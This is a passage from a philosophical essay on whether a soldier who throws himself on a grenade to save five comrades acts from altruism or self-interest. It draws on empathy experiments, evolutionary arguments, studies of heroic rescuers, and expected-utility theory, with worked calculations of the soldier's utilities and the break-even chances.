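May replies that this explanation is either implausible or no longer egoistic. He agrees that a helper who ultimately wants only to feel better might doubt whether music would achieve this. But Batson's group promised people a video that they had every reason to expect would cheer them up. On this explanation, those who helped anyway must have believed that helping was the only or best way to feel better. May compares this with an experiment in which people hear a joke and then choose a television programme. If more of them choose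 a comedy, we should suppose that the joke made them want to watch a comedy. It would be odd to suppose that they wanted any kind of entertainment but now believed that only a comedy could entertain them.

Suppose instead that the helper ultimately wants to be relieved of her sadness about this person *by this person's being helped*. May calls a desire *relational* if it concerns both oneself and someone else, and he asks whose benefit it requires. If a man wants to steal an enjoyable kiss from a woman and doesn't care how she feels about it, his desire is egoistic because it requires only his own benefit. But if a driver wants to be the one who rescues a woman trapped under a car, his desire requires that she benefit. The helper's desire also requires that the other person benefit, and egoism doesn't allow for any such ultimate desire.

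We can express May's point with a utility function. Let R be 1 if the helper feels relieved and 0 if she doesn't, and let H be 1 if the other person has been helped and 0 if not. The desire May describes gives

u = R × H

If someone falsely tells the helper that the other person has recovered, R is 1 and H is 0, so u is 0. If the same report is true, u is 1. Her experiences are the same in both cases, so u is an event-based function.

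A defender of the reduction could reply that perhaps the helper wants the relief that comes from *believing* that the person has been helped. This desire is specific enough to explain why the video is no substitute, but a comforting lie would fully satisfy it. It also seems less strange than May's comparison suggests. Someone whose dog is missing expects only news of the dog, not a comedy, to end her worry. To rule this reply out, experimenters would have to separate the belief from the fact, for example by letting people choose between helping without ever hearing the result and hearing a false but convincing report that all is well. The experiment in which helpers expected no news only partly does this.

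May's relational desire doesn't explain the soldier's choice, either. It is satisfied only if he feels relief because his comrades were saved, and he dies before he can feel it. If he gives the outcome with probability 0.9 a higher utility than the one with probability 0.1, he must have the simpler desire that they live.

Brunero thinks Sober and Wilson are wrong about the addict. He distinguishes between wanting something as a means and having a desire that happens to have a good effect. Alice, for example, wants her father to be healthy because she believes this will make her mother happy. She is using his health as a means, and the addict uses the people he helps in the same way. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and wanting this gives him a warm feeling. But he need not have any belief about where the feeling comes from, so it doesn't show what he is after.

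An egoist might answer that Barry also wants his concern for his father to bring him pleasant feelings. Brunero objects that any desire about one's own desires is about oneself. If such desires determine whether someone is egoistic, altruism is impossible by definition and no evidence could count for or against it.

Some helpers are more like Alice than Barry. Lincoln said he saved the piglets for his own peace of mind. Experiments can help distinguish the two kinds of helper. People who help Elaine in order to feel better should stop when they come to believe there is an easier way to feel better. In repeated experiments, Batson's group changed people's beliefs about whether there was an easier way, and those with high empathy mostly kept helping.

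Different rewards may have motivated helpers in different experiments, such as avoiding guilt in one and relieving sadness in another. Batson tests the egoistic explanations one at a time, and Cialdini objected to this in 1991. Batson assumes that experiments so similar should have a single explanation, and May adopts this assumption without defending it. A stronger experiment would remove every known reward for helping at once, by letting participants leave, forget, refuse in secret without guilt, and cheer up afterwards. The evidence so far makes the reduction look unlikely for people who feel strong empathy, but it can't prove that any particular helper had no ulterior motives.

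### Parents and natural selection

Sober and Wilson believe evolutionary theory can do better. They compare two mechanisms that might make parents care for their children. A hedonistic parent does whatever she believes will bring her the most pleasure and the least pain, while an altruistic parent does whatever she believes will be best for her children. Natural selection could have favoured either mechanism, depending on whether the necessary genes were available, how reliably the mechanism produced care, and how much energy it used. They find no important difference in availability or energy, so they base their argument on reliability.

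The hedonistic parent has to notice that her child is in trouble, then feel bad about it or believe that she will. She also has to believe that looking after the child will make her feel better than anything else she could do. If any of these steps fails, the child suffers. The altruistic mechanism doesn't depend on how closely the parent's feelings follow the child's welfare. Sober and Wilson compare the hedonistic mechanism to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in a needlessly complicated way.

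They think evolution most likely produced parents with both kinds of motive. Suppose a parent's feelings fail to prompt her to help her child in one emergency out of 20. If her motives are purely hedonistic, she neglects the child each time this happens. If she also cares about the child directly, and this concern independently fails just as often, she neglects the child in only one emergency out of 400.

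The main objection is that hedonistic motivation need not be unreliable. *Sober & Wilson's Evolutionary Arguments for Psychological Altruism* reports Stephen Stich's challenge that three of their four evolutionary arguments are unconvincing and that the remaining one ignores recent findings in cognitive science. Sober and Wilson treat the belief that caring for a child will bring the most pleasure as an ordinary belief, which a parent could lose given contrary evidence. But some of the states that guide our behaviour may be inborn and almost impossible to revise. If selection had made this belief unshakeable, a hedonistic parent would be as reliable as an altruistic one.

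The same difficulty affects the evidence from small children. Warneken and Tomasello (2007) found that 14-month-old children spontaneously help someone who seems to need it, which makes it hard to believe that people learn to help only through rewards and punishments. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an egoist could say that children are born believing that helping others will benefit them. That seems a surprising belief for a baby, and the egoist has no independent evidence for it.

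Brunero raises a different problem. He describes a parent who always does what she thinks best for her children, but who has this concern only because it brings her internal rewards, a mechanism he calls EGO-ALT. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, and this parent does exactly what an altruistic parent does, so the two are equally likely to have evolved. If Sober and Wilson reply that the two would behave differently, psychologists could look for the difference, and experiments could settle a question that Sober and Wilson say experiments can't.

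This is a good objection to the claim that evolution succeeds where psychology fails, but it gives less support to the reduction. By Brunero's own distinction, the rewards explain why the EGO-ALT parent has her concern but don't show what the concern is for. If she never treats her child's welfare as a means to feeling good, she wants her child to be well.

Brain research has not vindicated hedonism so far. In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued, mainly from work on rats, that the brain's reward centre is also its pleasure centre, so that pleasure is what ultimately drives us. She admitted that this was highly speculative. Kent Berridge and his colleagues later manipulated rats' brains and found that wanting something can be separated from liking it. Timothy Schroeder concludes from their work that the reward centre can activate the pleasure centre but is distinct from it. If so,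 an animal can be strongly motivated to get something without enjoying it.

### Rescuers, fighters and decorated soldiers

None of Batson's participants thought they might die. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) studied people who had risked death: recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which goes to civilians who risk their lives to save someone. They collected statements from published interviews with 51 recipients and had about 300 people rate whether each statement described a quick, intuitive decision or a deliberate one. The raters found the statements overwhelmingly intuitive, even when the rescuer would have had time to stop and think.

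The study has limits. The rescuers spoke after the event and may have said "I just did it" out of modesty, and journalists chose what to print. The study also leaves out people who died during a rescue, who could not be interviewed, and people who hesitated and did nothing, who received no medals. The ratings measure how people decided, not what they wanted. Still, they make it less likely that rescuers act because they have compared a moment of pride, or fifty years of guilt, with the rest of their lives, since someone who acts without thinking has not made that comparison. This weakens one experience-only explanation.

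Other psychologists have studied how people become attached to a group strongly enough to die for it. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues call this attachment *identity fusion*, a feeling of being at one with the group. They often measure it with pictures of two circles overlapping to different degrees, one for oneself and one for the group. In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), they asked Spaniards to imagine they could save fellow Spaniards from a runaway trolley by jumping in front of it. People fused with Spain were much more likely to say they would jump.

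*Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2014), by Swann, Gómez and colleagues, is closer to the soldier's choice, because its participants considered a case in which they could save five people from their country only by dying. More than 90% agreed that dying was the moral thing to do, but only strongly fused people tended to say they would do it. When the researchers hurried the participants, strongly fused people became more willing to die and weakly fused people became less willing. Strongly fused people also paid little attention to how many people they would save.

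That last result should make us careful about inferring what fused people want. Someone who cared only about his compatriots' lives would presumably be more willing to die for many than for one. Perhaps he finds any death in the group unbearable, or perhaps he wants to be loyal to the group whatever the outcome. Loyalty doesn't clearly support either side, because his desire is for an experience if feeling loyal would satisfy him, but not if he wants to actually *be* loyal.

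People risk nothing by saying that they would jump. In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between making money and sparing someone else electric shocks. People who faced the real choice were much more willing to take the money than people who only imagined it. We should expect the gap between imagined and real choices to be larger when helping means dying.

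*Brothers in Arms* (Whitehouse, McQuinn, Buhrmester and Swann, 2014) came closer to real behaviour by surveying 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 uprising. Most had been civilians before the war. Fusion with their battalions was extremely high. Front-line fighters were as closely bonded to their battalions as to their families, while those who had provided logistical support were closer to their families.

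These men had really risked death. But we can't tell from the survey whether they went to the front because of the bond or formed it there, and the survey necessarily left out those who had been killed. It does show that a man can come to feel about the people he fights beside much as he feels about his family. If Sober and Wilson are right about parents, the soldier's concern for his comrades may be of the same kind as a parent's concern for a child.

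Joseph Blake's *Death by Hand Grenade* (1978) used the records of American soldiers who won the Medal of Honor for shielding others from explosives with their bodies. Blake treated these deaths as examples of what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called altruistic suicide, in which a person dies because he is so closely tied to a group, and linked them to the cohesion of elite units. This agrees with the research on fusion. But an army awards medals for acts that witnesses survived to describe, and we don't know how many soldiers had the same chance and took shelter, so the records don't show how common the choice is. They also give little evidence about motives, because the army words its citations to honour the dead.

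A few people who risked death to save others have survived and explained why they did it. Matthew Croucher, a Royal Marine, set off a tripwire grenade in Afghanistan in 2008 and lay back on it with his rucksack between the grenade and his body. He survived almost unhurt, and later explained his choice in terms of casualties, as one between four men dead or badly wounded and one. His case differs from the soldier's in two ways. His rucksack and body armour gave him some hope of living, and he had triggered the grenade himself, which may have made the prospect of guilt worse.

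### Can an unreflective act reveal a utility function?

Decision theory can apply to people who risk their lives even if they mostly act without thinking, because it doesn't require anyone to calculate. A utility function only represents preferences, and someone can have a preference without stopping to consider it. A driver who brakes for a child prefers stopping to hitting the child, even though she hasn't calculated anything.

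Some movements don't express a preference. When something flies at your face, you will probably blink even if you know that a sheet of glass is in the way. The blink doesn't depend on what you believe would happen if you kept your eyes open. So one way to find out whether covering a grenade is more like blinking or more like braking is to ask what the soldier would do if his beliefs were different. If he would throw himself on the grenade even when he believed that the room was empty, or that his comrades were safe behind a wall, he is following a drill. If he would do it only when he believed that it would protect someone, his act depends on its expected result, however quickly he moves.

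Training complicates this, because a soldier may have rehearsed his response so often that he covers the grenade before he notices who is nearby. Mill allowed for such acts when he separated will from desire. We can learn little from them about what a soldier wants at the time, though we may learn more about what he wanted when he agreed to the training.

Even an act that clearly expresses a preference reveals very little by itself. If the soldier covers the grenade, and does so because of what he believes and wants, we learn that

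EU(cover) > EU(shelter)

Both an event-based function and an experience-only one can satisfy this inequality, given suitable numbers, even if the soldier has an hour to think it over. To find out which kind of function he has, we need to know whether he would still cover the grenade if he could forget his comrades' deaths, and whether he would choose differently if his death made no difference to them.

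## Stating desires as desires for events

On the face-value reading, the object of a desire is a *proposition*, something that can be true or false, such as "the five comrades live." We can think of a proposition as the set of world-states in which it is true. The soldier's desire is *fulfilled*, or satisfied in Korsgaard's objective sense, if the proposition is true, whatever he feels.

Changing the proposition slightly makes the desire a different one. Three situations illustrate this. In the first, the soldier covers the grenade and the five live. In the second, he shelters, but the grenade is a dud and he sees that nobody is hurt. In the third, he shelters, the five die, and a medic convinces him that they survived.

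| What he wants | He covers it and they live | He shelters and it is a dud | He shelters, they die and the medic deceives him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That the five live | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| That he saves the five | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| That he knows the five are alive | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| That he feels sure the five are alive | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

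Only the desire to feel sure is a desire for an experience. Knowing that the five are alive may feel exactly like being deceived into believing it, but the soldier can't know it unless it is true. If he covers the grenade, he dies before he can know or feel sure that they survived, so neither of those desires explains why he covers it. Wanting the five to live would explain it, and so would wanting to save them himself, though a man who mainly wanted to be their rescuer would be a little disappointed if the grenade turned out to be a dud.

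The proposition that the five live doesn't mention the soldier, although the desire is his. In *Philosophical Egoism*, Schmid (2010) uses the title phrase, borrowed from Martin Hollis, for the view that people act only on their own desires, whatever those desires are about. This view is compatible with altruism, as Feinberg's reply about ownership implies, but Schmid rejects it. He thinks that someone who moves along a bench to make room for a stranger may be acting directly on the stranger's wish to sit down, without any further wish of his own. Perhaps the soldier likewise acts on his comrades' desire to live, but Schmid deliberately discusses small courtesies instead of heroic acts, so he gives us little reason to think so. Even if it were true, we could still write a utility function for the soldier, because Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses "utility" for everything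 that motivates an agent, including motives we wouldn't ordinarily call desires.

### Harsanyi's case for outside outcomes

Harsanyi rejects happiness theory mainly because people want more than pleasant states of mind. They also want money, success and other people's love, and they want the people they care about to be happy. Some of these are experiences, but they are other people's. A father who wants his daughter to be happy wants something to happen in her mind, which is an event outside his own.

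He adds that people want to actually have these things, not live in what he calls a fool's paradise, even if they could never tell the difference. He also points out that basing important decisions on false beliefs is dangerous. This is true, but it weakens his argument, because a man who cared only about his own experiences would also avoid illusions that might hurt him later. The soldier lying on the grenade has no later decisions to make. If he still wants his comrades to really live, the danger of acting on a false belief can't be his reason.

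Harsanyi considers altruism perhaps the most important objection to happiness theory. The theory implies that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for their own happiness, which he finds absurd. But psychological hedonists already accept this implication, so calling it absurd won't persuade them. Batson's experiments give them more reason to change their minds.

Harsanyi calls a desire *autonomous* if it doesn't depend on the pleasure we expect from fulfilling it or the pain we expect from not fulfilling it. He argues that people sometimes eat simply because they are hungry, when their hunger isn't unpleasant and they have hardly thought about how much they will enjoy the food. In the same way, people sometimes look something up simply because they are curious.

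If he is right about hunger and curiosity, psychological hedonism is false, but the reduction might still be true. An autonomous desire can be for an experience, as when someone wants to find out what a strange fruit tastes like without expecting to enjoy it. Desires for other people's happiness and for real accomplishments are the ones that count against the reduction.

People can even acquire such desires for selfish reasons. Harsanyi describes a lonely man who decides that a few close friends would make his life richer. The man realises that he will benefit most if he sincerely cares about his friends, so he sets out to do so and succeeds. He now wants them to be well for their own sake, and he might make a sacrifice for them that his original plan could not have justified.

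In one place, though, Harsanyi treats fulfilment and feeling as the same thing. He defines a person's *satisfaction level* as the degree to which his present and expected experiences and circumstances satisfy his present preferences. He describes this as a general feeling that the person can observe in himself, and claims that measuring utility by it is exactly equivalent to measuring it by how far his preferences are satisfied. This equivalence can't hold for the soldier. In his last second he may feel as satisfied as anyone can who thinks his friends have a 0.9 chance of living, and he feels this whether they go on to live or die.

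Ramsey had already separated wanting from pleasure in his 1926 paper, *Truth and Probability*. He warned against confusing his theory with the psychology of the utilitarians, in which pleasure was dominant. He assumed only that people seek what they want, which might be their own pleasure, other people's pleasure or anything else. He also called a proposition *ethically neutral* for a person if two worlds that differ only in whether it is true always have equal value for that person. If the reduction is true of the soldier, then what happens to the five after his death is ethically neutral for him, assuming he has no afterlife in which he could learn about it.

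### Savage's consequences and Jeffrey's propositions

To write a utility function for the soldier, we need to choose its domain. The two classic systems of decision theory that came after Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern have different domains, and one of them can seem to leave out the comrades.

In the system that the statistician Leonard Savage first published in 1954, an agent is uncertain about the *state* of the world, and each *act* open to him has a *consequence* in each state. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) illustrates this with a man making an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. He assigns probabilities to the states of the egg and utilities to the consequences.

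On Savage's definition, the comrades' survival can be a consequence for the soldier, even though he is dead by then and it happens to them. Savage defines a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person", and suggests that we could call consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". Taken alone, these phrases might seem to exclude the comrades' survival, but his list of possible consequences includes money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God, and ends with anything the person could be concerned about. Savage is separating what the agent cares about from the facts that determine which consequence the agent gets, and he isn't restricting utility to experiences.

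We can put the soldier's choice in this form if we describe the states so that they don't depend on what he does. Assume that covering the grenade never kills comrades who would otherwise have lived. There are then three states:

| | The five live whatever he does (0.2) | The five live only if he covers it (0.7) | The five die whatever he does (0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He covers it | He dies, they live | He dies, they live | He dies, they die |
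| He shelters | He lives, they live | He lives, they die | He lives, they die |

The probabilities match the original ones, since the five live with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if he covers the grenade and 0.2 if he shelters.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dispensed with consequences and argued in *Frameworks for preference* (1974) that preference ranks propositions. On his view, an agent's acts are propositions he can make true, because the agent is part of nature. Samet and Schmeidler (2023), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, point out that Savage assigns probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, whereas Jeffrey assigns both to the same propositions. The soldier can therefore assign both a probability and a utility to "the five live" and to "he covers the grenade."

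Jeffrey needs only one basic rule for utilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A given A or B) + U(B) × P(B given A or B)

In words, if a proposition can be true in two ways, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. The proposition that the soldier covers the grenade can be true with the five living or with the five dying, so its utility is the same weighted sum we wrote for EU(cover).

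This makes event-based desires easy to state, but also easy to misread. Suppose the soldier hasn't yet decided and thinks he is equally likely to cover the grenade or shelter. Learning that the five will live would be evidence that he is going to cover it, and would raise his probability of dying from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Learning that they will die would lower it to about 0.11. If he values his own life highly enough, "the five live" could therefore have a lower utility for him than "the five die", even though he wants them to live. To find out what he wants for them, we have to hold his fate fixed and ask whether he prefers "he dies, the five live" to "he dies, the five die".

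### The soldier's four concerns

Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which follow Jeffrey, give a way to decide how much detail the description of an outcome needs. Schwarz says a proposition has *uniform utility* for an agent if the agent doesn't care how it comes true. A *concern* is a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about, so it has uniform utility. We want the coarsest such descriptions, which leave out every detail that makes no difference to the agent.

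We can find the soldier's concerns by dividing propositions until he stops caring about the differences:

1. Start with the proposition that he dies. This doesn't have uniform utility, because he would rather die with the five living than die with the five dying. Divide it into those two.
2. Take the proposition that he dies and the five live. We could divide it again by whether it rains in Lisbon that evening, but he doesn't care about that, so we stop.
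3. Do the same with the proposition that he lives.

This gives four concerns, which are the four cells of the original table. Exactly one of them must be true. Each concern is a set of world-states, and he values all the states within a set equally.

Four is a small number because the example is simple. If each of the six men could live or die independently, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 12 if the soldier cared only about his own survival and how many of the other five survived. A real soldier would also care about wounds, the families of the dead and much else. Savage thinks it is ridiculous to try to plan a whole life in full detail, and that people have to confine their attention to small, artificially simple worlds. He knows of no general rule for choosing one, and leaves the choice to judgement and experience.

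Schwarz gives an example with numbers. An agent wants to be free of pain and to be admired, and assigns these utilities:

| | Admired | Not admired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pain | 5 | 0 |
| Pain | 1 | −5 |

Pain by itself is not one of this agent's concerns, and how bad it is depends on what the agent believes. If p is the probability of being admired given that the agent is in pain, the utility of pain is

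1 × p − 5 × (1 − p) = 6p − 5

This is 0.4 when p is 0.9 and −3.8 when p is 0.2. The agent's basic desires are the same in both cases. Similarly, the soldier may think dying on the grenade is worth choosing when it will probably save his friends, and dread it when it probably won't, without any change in what he ultimately wants.

An agent's concerns need not be about the agent. In one exercise, Schwarz imagines someone whose only basic desire is that a certain person in India is happy. This agent has just two concerns, that the person is happy and that the person is not. The agent would give the same utility to a delightful life and a miserable life of his own if the person in India were equally happy in both.

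### Outcomes that are too coarse

Suppose we left the comrades out and used only two outcomes, that the soldier lives and that he dies. When he covers the grenade, we would have to conclude that he prefers dying to living. But if another grenade landed near him when he was alone, he would dive behind a wall, and we would have to conclude the opposite. No utility function over these two outcomes fits both choices. He would seem either irrational or suicidal, though his behaviour makes sense.

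The economist Amartya Sen described a similar case, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss at length in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* Offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, a guest takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium, she takes the small one. If the outcomes are just slice sizes, she prefers medium to small in one case and small to medium in the other. Her choices stop looking inconsistent once we learn that she is being polite and never takes the largest slice. For her, "the medium slice, leaving a larger one" and "the medium slice, leaving only a smaller one" are different outcomes.

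Many economists do define utility over material goods. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks they and the philosophers are mostly talking past each other. The economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they need a restricted utility function that yields definite predictions about what people buy. Philosophers usually want a general account of how an agent should act on his beliefs, whatever his goals. We need the second kind of theory for the soldier's case, since a utility function over his possessions couldn't explain why he covers the grenade.

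### Outcomes that are too fine

The guest's choices made sense once we described the outcomes more finely. Unfortunately, we can do the same for any choices whatever. Broome has an example in which Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences go round in a circle, which violates *transitivity*, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. But we can distinguish staying at home when he could have gone to Rome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He might think the second cowardly. His ranking is then consistent:

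home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

We can always get this result if we describe each outcome by the option the agent takes and the options he had, and then assign 1 to every outcome he chooses and 0 to every outcome he turns down. He then maximises his utility whatever he does. A soldier who covered grenades only on Tuesdays would count as being as rational as anyone else, and his utility function would explain nothing about him. Batson's critics had the same freedom when they invented a new internal reward for each act of helping.

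In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to have a preference between them. By this standard, cowardice may justify distinguishing Maurice's two ways of staying at home, but the day of the week doesn't justify distinguishing two grenades. The proposal matters for what Broome calls moderate Humeanism in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, the view that no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preferences are. That view is hard to defend if we need standards for single preferences before we can say which patterns are inconsistent.

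Schwarz objects that Broome's rule misdescribes people whose preferences are irrational. Suppose reason requires us to be indifferent between x and y, but someone prefers x and will pay to get it. By Broome's rule, x and y are the same outcome and have the same utility, so she fails to maximise her expected utility when she pays for x. Yet she does what she should, given what she wants. It would be better to say that x has the higher utility for her and that she chose well, but that her desire for x is irrational.

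The objection matters here because the dispute over the soldier's case is about what people want, and Broome's rule could let a theory of rationality settle that psychological question. If a dying man can rationally prefer that his friends live, as nearly everyone believes, the rule gives us the same four outcomes as before. But some people might hold that only a person's own experiences can give him reason to prefer anything. Under Broome's rule, they would have to treat the two outcomes in which the soldier dies as one, so his utility function could not represent a preference between them even if he had one.

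Schwarz would put no limit on how finely we describe outcomes, and he accepts that, as a result, expected utility theory on its own fits any behaviour. A 2017 reply to Broome, *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, similarly argues that the standard theory presupposes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, so it cannot be used to judge whether a description is legitimate. We then need other evidence to find out which differences matter to the agent.

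We can ask which distinctions would affect the soldier's other choices. Savage suggests a test for indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a tiny bonus to either should make the agent prefer it. He admits that the test assumes we already know what counts as a tiny bonus. If the soldier would give up a month's pay to improve his comrades' chances even with the guilt-removing pill, we have good reason to distinguish outcomes by whether the comrades live. We can leave out the day of the week if he would give up nothing to have the grenade land on a Tuesday.

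### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't settle the domain either. As Baccelli and Mongin describe it, the agent has preferences over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to the members of some set of final outcomes. The axioms concern how these preferences fit together. Given any two lotteries, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them, and the resulting ranking must be transitive. A continuity axiom rules out outcomes so good or bad that no change in the probabilities could compensate for them. The best-known axiom, *independence*, requires that an agent who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefer a mixture of p and any third lottery r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions.

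For example, suppose the soldier prefers covering the grenade to sheltering, and then learns that it has an even chance of being a dud. If it is a dud, everyone lives whatever he does, so independence requires him still to prefer covering it. But he might be embarrassed to be found lying on a dud. In that case "everyone lives" is really two outcomes, one with embarrassment and one without, and independence no longer applies in this simple way. So we can't say whether he has violated an axiom until we know what his outcomes are.

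The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous apparent violation. In millions of francs, his agent makes two choices:

| | First option | Second option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | 500 with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

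Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. But no utility function over sums of money allows this pair. Taking the certain 100 requires

0.11 × U(100) > 0.10 × U(500) + 0.01 × U(0)

and taking the chance of 500 in the second choice requires the opposite. Some philosophers reply that getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than simply getting nothing, so the two are different outcomes and there is no violation. Baccelli and Mongin find this too easy. When they develop the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they can either keep the axiom or reproduce the choices Allais had in mind, but not both.

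A soldier might have a preference of the same kind. He may think it worse for the five to die when he could have covered the grenade than for them to die when nobody could have helped. This makes no difference in the original choice, because whenever he shelters there, he could have covered the grenade. To predict what he would do in other emergencies with the same function, we would need to divide "he lives, the five die" into two outcomes.

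The axioms allow outcomes to be experiences, sums of money or whole world-states. They also don't require the agent to care about every difference between outcomes. A soldier can satisfy all the axioms if he cares only about whether the five live, or if he is indifferent between dying with the five alive and dying with the five dead.

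## Putting numbers on the soldier's preferences

According to economics lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, preferences over lotteries can be represented by expected utility if and only if they are continuous and satisfy independence. If the soldier's preferences meet both conditions, we can find his utilities by asking him to compare lotteries over the four outcomes.

We are free to choose two of the numbers. Let 100 be the utility of the outcome he likes best, in which all six men live, and let 0 be the utility of the one he likes least, in which all six die. Now ask him to compare two options. In one, he dies for certain and the five live. The other is a lottery in which either all six live or all six die. If the chance that all six live is 0.99, he takes the lottery. If it is 0.5, he would rather die and know that the others are safe. We keep narrowing the range until he is indifferent,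 and we will suppose that this happens at 0.8. The two options then have equal utility, so:

U(he dies, the five live) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

Next we ask him to compare the same kind of lottery with surviving alone for certain. Suppose he is indifferent when the chance that all six live is 0.3. Surviving alone then has a utility of 30.

| | The five live | The five die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He dies | 80 | 0 |
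| He lives | 100 | 30 |

These answers belong to one imaginary soldier, and another might give very different ones. We can check whether his answers are consistent by asking a third question, which compares surviving alone for certain with a lottery in which he dies either way but the five may live. He should be indifferent when their chance of living is 0.375, because 0.375 × 80 = 30. If he says 0.6 instead, no utility function fits all three answers.

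The table also rules out the guilt account, on which he covers the grenade because death would be better than living on after the five had died. This soldier gives surviving alone 30 and dying along with them 0, so he would rather live with the guilt than die without saving anyone.

### The calculation and the break-even chance

We can now complete the two sums:

EU(cover) = 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72

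EU(shelter) = 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44

The soldier covers the grenade. If covering it gave the five a chance p of living, it would be worth 80p to him, so he breaks even when 80p = 44, or p = 0.55. He covers the grenade if he thinks the chance is higher than this and shelters if he thinks it is lower. Suppose the grenade is so powerful that his body would protect the others only half the time. Covering it is then worth 40, so he takes shelter, even though he wants his comrades to live just as much as before.

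This threshold exists because of the gap between 80 and 0, which an experience-only function would not allow.

The soldier gives his own life more weight than a comrade's, but he is still willing to die for all five when the odds are good. A man who only wanted to save as many lives as possible would weigh all six lives equally. He would give utilities of about 83 to dying for the others and 17 to surviving alone, and he would cover the grenade whenever p was above 0.4. At p = 0.5, covering it saves 2.5 lives on average and sheltering saves 2, yet our soldier shelters.

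The threshold also depends on how likely the five are to live without his help. If that chance is q, he covers the grenade when

80p > 100q + 30(1 − q)

which is the same as p > 0.375 + 0.875q.

| Chance that the five live if he shelters | Chance needed if he covers the grenade |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | More than 0.375 |
| 0.2 | More than 0.55 |
| 0.5 | More than about 0.81 |
| 0.7 | More than about 0.99 |
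| 0.8 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, sheltering is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86, while even a certain rescue is worth only 80. We obtained the utilities from the soldier's answers about lotteries rather than from what he did with the grenade, so his behaviour could prove these predictions wrong. If an egoist instead works out the soldier's hidden reward from his choice, that choice can't prove the egoist wrong.

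### What the number 80 measures

We could have chosen other numbers for the best and worst outcomes. Suppose we multiply every utility by a positive number a and then add any number b. Since the probabilities for each act sum to 1, its expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b. The same act therefore still has the higher expected utility.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions that some theorists assign 0 to any proposition that is logically certain, such as "the five live or they don't", so that a positive number marks news the agent would welcome. If the soldier thinks he is equally likely to cover the grenade or shelter, that proposition has a utility of 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 44 = 58 on our original scale. To move it to 0, we subtract 58 from every utility.

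| | Original scale | After subtracting 58 | After multiplying by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six live | 100 | 42 | 1,000 |
| He dies, the five live | 80 | 22 | 800 |
| He lives, the five die | 30 | −28 | 300 |
| All six die | 0 | −58 | 0 |
| Covering the grenade | 72 | 14 | 720 |
| Sheltering | 44 | −14 | 440 |
| Break-even chance | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Only comparisons between gaps carry over from one scale to another. The gap between surviving alone and dying for the five is 2.5 times the gap between dying for them and everyone living, whichever column we use. But we can't say that dying for the five is 80% as good as everyone living, because that figure falls to about 52% after we subtract 58.

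We got the number 80 from the chance at which the soldier would exchange one prospect for another, so it doesn't measure an amount of feeling either. A calm man and a terrified man could both have settled on 0.8, and the soldier will feel nothing when he is dead and the five are alive. We also can't compare this 80 with the 292,000 units of life he gives up, because one unit was the value of an ordinary waking hour when we tested the experience-only accounts.

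His feelings can still affect the number. Utility covers everything that motivates him, so the 80 already includes his fear of dying, and subtracting something for that fear would count it twice. We also can't compare his number with another man's. If a second soldier gives 90 to the same outcome, he may care more about his comrades or less about his own life.

### A soldier who won't gamble with his comrades' lives

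We could find the number 80 only because there was a chance at which the soldier was indifferent. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a chance exists. Under this axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, he is indifferent between B and some lottery between A and C.

Suppose another soldier says he would never gamble with his comrades' lives. He would rather die for certain, with the five safe, than accept a lottery in which all six live with probability 0.999999, or any other probability below 1. But if the five were going to survive anyway, he would prefer to survive too.

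No number can represent how he feels about dying for the five. He turns down the lottery at every p below 1, so the number must be greater than 100p for every such p, and therefore at least 100. But he likes dying for the five less than everyone living, so the number must also be below 100.

Treating the deaths of the five as infinitely bad would not solve this. They have a 0.1 chance of dying if the soldier covers the grenade and a 0.8 chance if he shelters, so both acts would have an expected utility of minus infinity. We could no longer use the theory to rank the two acts, although the choice is obvious to him.

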